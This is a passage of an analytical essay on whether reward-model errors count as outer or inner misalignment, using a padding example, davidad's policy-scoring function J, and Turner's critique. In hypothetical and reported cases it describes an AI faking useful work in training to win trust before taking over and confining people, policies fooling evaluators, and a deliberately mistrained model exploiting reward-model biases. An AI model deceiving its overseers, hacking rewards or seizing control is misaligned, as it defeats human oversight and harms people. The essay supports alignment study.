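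Mixed boundaries can do more harm when people use them to divide up work. Suppose a company has a labels team, which makes sure that human judgements are right, and a policy team, which makes sure that the policy pursues the reward it receives. The labels team regards everything trained on the judgements as the system. If a reward model misreads good labels, the labels team calls that an inner problem and leaves it to the policy team. The policy team regards only the policy as the system, so it calls a wrong score an outer problem and leaves it to the labels team. For the three-answer policy with β = 0.5, the responsibilities look like this:

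| Error | Size | According to the labels team | According to the policy team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling error | 0 | outer, our job | outer, their job |
| Reward model error | 2.75 | inner, their job | outer, their job |
| Shortfall | −1.36 | inner, their job | inner, our job |

Both teams have succeeded by their own standards, because the labels are perfect and the policy gets a higher learned score than the best policy would. Yet the policy writes useless padding more than two-thirds of the time. Likewise, neither team would have anything left to do in the thought experiment in *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, because its human signal is perfect and its agent has no misaligned inner objective.

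Neither team has misused the terms, and each boundary is reasonable. The plan assigns the reward model error to neither team only because it uses both boundaries. Using either one throughout would work. If both teams drew the boundary around the policy, the labels team would have to deliver a good reward model as well as good labels. If both drew it around the two models, the policy team would be responsible for the reward model.

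Jiang has a mathematical example of the same kind of problem. Suppose a game ends in a win with probability p, which depends on how well the player has played. We can redescribe the ending so that the player enters room A with probability p and room B otherwise. Button A wins in room A and button B wins in room B. An expert who can tell the rooms apart always wins, however badly it played earlier, so it has no reason to play well. A learner who can't tell them apart does best by always pressing button A, and then wins only with probability p. The expert's demonstrations of the earlier play can be useless to that learner. The expert is optimal for its own boundary, and the problem arises only when it is combined with a learner that has a different boundary.

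### Should people stop classifying failures this way?

One alignment researcher has argued that people should stop classifying failures as "outer" or "inner", based partly on an informal quiz given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The quiz described an AI that writes code changes for human programmers. Throughout training, the programmers judge correctly whether each change is useful. After deployment, the AI confines people and makes them spend all day approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In a longer version, the AI had noticed that it was in training and had written useful code only to win the programmers' trust while planning to take over. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. The longer version only adds detail to the same story, so if it is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter version can't be clearly outer misalignment.

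The quiz had a small sample, and the researchers soon changed their minds when they discussed it. Their answers are therefore better evidence about quick intuitions than about considered views. But many labels in conversation and in print probably come from quick intuitions too.

The quiz's author accepts that some cases, such as CoastRunners and CoinRun, are easy to classify, but thinks the distinction is mainly useful for structuring a plan. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for situations where the AI would still behave badly and fix those. Even for this purpose, the author would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and talk about feedback quality and the training data distribution instead.

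Whether a failure counts as bad feedback or bad generalization depends on how developers define good feedback. If it means rewarding useful code, the programmers in the quiz gave good feedback and the failure came from generalization. If it means rewarding useful code written for the right reasons, they gave bad feedback, because they rewarded an AI that was deceiving them. RLHF has the same ambiguity, since "the feedback process" could mean the labelers alone or the labelers together with the reward model. Developers who plan in this way still have to answer the boundary question, but they answer it before anything has gone wrong, when they can still assign the work.

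The researcher who proposed asking whether training rewarded the bad behavior defends the terms only for training in which rewards depend solely on external behavior. If rewards also depend on the model's thoughts or motivations, the researcher agrees that the terms stop being meaningful. Ngo is less concerned about this case in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. He argues that if developers could penalize a network's internal activations, better rewards could prevent more failures, so more failures would count as outer. He thinks this is an advantage of his definition, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a useful step towards fixing it. Ordinary RLHF rewards only external behavior, because a plain reward model scores only text, but one must still decide whether to ask if the bad behavior was rewarded in the policy's training or in the reward model's.

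### Dividing responsibility, or separating threats from goals

The advice to state how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the training process came with an explanation of why the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" are confusing. On this account, people first used them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A reward function for an AGI is obviously incomplete if it permits kidnapping. But the designers of a narrow question-answering system feel they shouldn't have to mention kidnapping, so it is unclear whether the reward was wrong or the system generalized badly.

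This explains the kidnapping example well but not the padding example. A reward model for a fully general AI could also learn from correct comparisons and then misjudge an unfamiliar answer, and the label would still depend on the boundary. The advice is sound for both examples, and it would have helped the two teams above if they had also said who was responsible for training the reward model.

A reply to this advice attributed the confusion instead to people using "outer" and "inner" both for threats and for the goals of one kind of safety plan. As a threat, outer misalignment is a catastrophe caused by bad reward signals, while inner misalignment is a catastrophe caused by a model pursuing undesirable objectives, whether or not the rewards were bad. As a goal, outer alignment means having a reward process that would lead to good enough outcomes if the AI maximized it as well as it could.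 Inner alignment means ensuring that the AI does try to maximize it, including in new situations.

Developers can deal with a threat without achieving the corresponding goal. For instance, AI control researchers try to prevent misaligned models from doing harm, which addresses the inner threat without solving inner alignment. The person who gave the original advice agreed that this was probably a clearer way to describe the confusion.

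The reply also pointed out that a reward process only has to be good enough for the AI that developers have. In the three-answer example, the same reward model is arguably good enough at β = 2, where training improves the policy, but clearly not at β = 0.5, where training makes it worse. So even with the boundary fixed, whether the outer goal has been met depends on the policy. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to finish the outer half first and not return to it.

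### A function that scores whole policies

*Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022) redraws the split more formally. It starts with a function J that gives a whole policy a single score, based on everything the policy would do, even in rare situations that training never samples. "Reward Specification" means finding a J whose nearly optimal policies are all desirable. "Adequate Policy Learning" means finding a policy that is nearly optimal according to J.

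Success at both would be enough. If every policy whose score is within ε of the maximum is safe, and training finds such a policy with probability greater than p, then training finds a safe policy with probability greater than p. This holds whether or not the policy contains a mesa-optimizer. In davidad's view, mesa-optimizers help to explain why Adequate Policy Learning is difficult, but removing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An exact digital copy of an ethical person would contain plenty of internal optimization and could be safe, while a policy with no bad goals could still kill people through incompetence.

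The label for a reward model error now depends on the choice of J. If J is a policy's mean learned score in the three-answer example, the best policy always writes padding and scores 4, so the specification has failed. If J is the mean score that labelers would give, the best policy always writes the good answer and scores 2, but the policy trained with β = 0.5 scores 0.62, so the policy learning has failed. Choosing J therefore determines the label much as choosing a boundary does. Using J has the advantage that a formal argument can't begin until someone has written J down, whereas people can argue about "inner misalignment" for a long time without noticing that they mean different systems.

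In the comments, Erik Jenner objected that if J covers all of a policy's behavior, then detecting deceptive policies becomes part of Reward Specification, which is not how most people use the terms. The reply was that J needs no special detector, because a dangerous deceptive policy must do something bad in some situation, which J will score low. Turner thought it extremely probable that some policies could fool J into scoring bad behavior highly, and davidad agreed for most choices of J but classed any such weakness as an outer alignment problem.

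Computing J would probably be extremely hard, as davidad acknowledges. Reward Specification only has to define J, and finding reliable bounds on its value is part of Adequate Policy Learning. By that reasoning, if J is what labelers would say and a reward model is a practical way to estimate it, then the reward model's errors belong to the policy learning half. This gives the neglected error a place in the decomposition, but it also makes that half of the problem much bigger than "inner alignment" suggests.

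### Turner's objection to the plan itself

Even if everyone agreed on a boundary, Turner would still object to the strategy of writing an objective that captures what we want, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He thinks this replaces one hard problem with two that may each be harder. He argues that an AI that cares about making diamonds will make them, while an AI that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects will look for ways to fool the evaluator. Developers who choose the second design then need an evaluator that a superintelligence can't fool, which the first design wouldn't require.

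Turner prefers to think of a loss function as a chisel that shapes a network's internal computations, so the loss doesn't have to describe the goals the network should end up with. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without wanting the dog to value lifting its paws in itself. Turner also argues that human values never came from inner alignment to a reward. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing the output of his brain's reward circuitry. If so, trying to eliminate inner alignment failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner considers this modest evidence against the outer and inner frame, worth about one bit, which would double the odds against it.

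The people this criticism concerns have accepted part of it. In a passage Turner quotes, Hubinger says the terms are based on the assumption of one recipe, in which developers first look for a loss function that is itself aligned and then aim for a model that optimizes it. He calls this "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology". Christiano, commenting on a draft, said a reward needn't exactly capture what people want. It could be enough for the two to correlate in the situations the agent can reach, so that the agent can't predict where they differ. Turner says his criticism doesn't apply equally to everything people have called outer and inner alignment.

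Turner's view handles some reward model errors well. If rewards matter only through the changes they make to a network, then a score of 20 has no effect when the policy never writes that answer in training, while a score of 4 for common padding changes the network a lot. The view fits best-of-n sampling less well, because there developers keep the reward model and use it to select every answer. Developers who never intend their policy to care about reward still need fairly accurate scores for the answers it writes, since over-optimization happens in ordinary training runs without a superintelligence looking for loopholes. Turner accepts that, all else being equal, it is better to reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior, but he rejects the demand that the reward be safe to maximize without limit.

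### Naming the stage that failed

For most practical purposes, it would be clearer to say which stage of training failed. "The reward model overrated padding after learning from correct comparisons" is longer than "inner misalignment", but it means the same thing whether the reader draws the boundary around the policy or around both models. Developers can also test it by replacing the reward model's scores and retraining.

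Reporting errors by stage gives more information than classifying them as inner or outer. If there are 30 labeling errors, 50 reward model errors and 20 policy errors, the inner share is 20% when reward model errors count as outer and 70% when they count as inner. Readers can calculate both percentages from the three counts, but they can't recover the counts from either percentage. A company that assigned its teams by stage would also notice immediately if nobody was responsible for the reward model.

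The sizes of the errors still depend on a standard of comparison. Jiang points out that the boundary affects the best achievable reward, because an agent that sees more can do better, but not a given policy's expected reward, which one can estimate by running the policy. In the three-answer example, the best policy writes B wherever we draw the boundary, so the regret is always 1.38. If labelers could check facts that the policy couldn't know, developers would first have to say whether to compare the policy with one that knew them.

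The list of stages must also match the training method. DPO has no reward model stage, and best-of-n needs an extra stage for selecting the draft. In OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, part of the fault may lie in how the company combined several reward signals, rather than in the labels, any one reward model or how the policy learned. Values that a reward model inherits from its base model come from an even earlier stage. These complications are tolerable because they reflect differences in what developers built. It can also be unclear which stage is at fault. If the only comparison that includes an answer happens to rank it wrongly, one could blame either the sample of labels or the model that relied on it.

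The biggest weakness is that "policy" covers failures that need very different responses. One policy might run to the right out of habit, while another behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training. The strict 2019 vocabulary was designed for something close to this difference, since it classifies learned models by whether they run a search of their own and what that search is for. Even the quiz's author does not object to calling gradient descent the outer optimizer and an optimizer inside the trained model the inner one. Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model shows why developers may need that vocabulary too. It exploited five reward model biases that training had never rewarded. Calling this a policy failure correctly names the stage but omits the general aim of pleasing reward models, which developers would have to find and remove.
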